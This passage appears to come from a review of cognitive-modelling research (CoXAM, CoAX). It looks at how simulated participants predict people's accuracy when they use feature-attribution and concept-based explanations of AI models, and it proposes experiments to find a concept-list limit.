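Contributions of +3, +1 and +1 have a clarity of 1. With +3, −1 and −1, the clarity falls to 0.2, and the model takes longer and makes more mistakes.

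A controller, trained by trial and error, chooses the strategy with the highest value:

value = probability of being right − γ × expected time

The setting γ determines how much accuracy each second saved is worth. At 0.01, saving two seconds is worth two percentage points of accuracy. When the experiment alternated between trees and weights, the model selected following the wine tree, which took 9.1 seconds, over using a general sense of the weights, which was slightly more accurate but took 11.1 seconds.

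Rawshan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the average accuracies of people and of CoXAM in 12 conditions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. CoXAM was again fitted to the same answers it was compared with, by adjusting three settings for each person. It matched people less closely when the task was to change an attribute to alter the output, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 5.5 points.

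CoXAM suggests causes of people's accuracy that average scores don't show. For wine, it predicts 73.3% accuracy when people use a general sense of the weights, but only 48.1% when they use rough arithmetic, which is hard with large numbers. These figures come from simulations, and the online experiment didn't record which strategy each person used. But the prediction could be tested, for example by teaching each strategy to a different group.

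### Whether either approach could find a concept limit

A language model can process hundreds of concepts in one prompt, whereas people may tire and overlook the later ones, and they need about another second to check a photo for each concept. Even if the model's score stays level as the list grows, people may fail with a much shorter list. If its score falls, the cause may be something that doesn't affect people, such as the format of the prompt. Simulated participants are more useful for discarding explanations that contain little information, provided that the test prevents them from using shortcuts.

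Cognitive models include only the human limits that their designers build in. *CoAX* simulated explanations with one to nine attributes. As the number of attributes grew, virtual participants did worse without an explanation in view but better with signed bars. The equation for adding up signed bars has no penalty for the number of bars, so this result doesn't show that people would cope with more bars. In the apartment-price experiments, people shown eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than people shown two, though they had to multiply each weight by a value, which signed bars make unnecessary.

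CoXAM could predict that performance declines with longer lists of concepts. If all concepts contribute equally and their signs are random, the average clarity falls from 0.27 with 8 concepts to 0.14 with 32, so decisions should become slower and less accurate. The controller could avoid this by attending to only a few concepts, as many of the interviewed students did. The human data don't show which would happen, because the experiment compared only three and six weights and found no significant difference.

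Rawshan and colleagues describe concept-based explanations as a direct extension of their approach, with concepts replacing attributes, but they haven't tested this. For photos, the model would also need to simulate people looking for each concept and sometimes missing it, since participants in the ticking experiment overlooked 28% to 43% of the labelled concepts. Both cognitive-modelling papers present their simulations as a way to form hypotheses, with studies of people still needed to confirm the results.

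The ticking experiment could provide a first test. Researchers could fit a model to the ticks, times and choices of people with 8 and 16 concepts, then use it to predict the results for 32 before looking at them. Groups of 25 may be too small to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, since the standard error of each group's accuracy was about 5 points. Even if a model passed, researchers would still need new data from people with longer lists before using it to set a limit.
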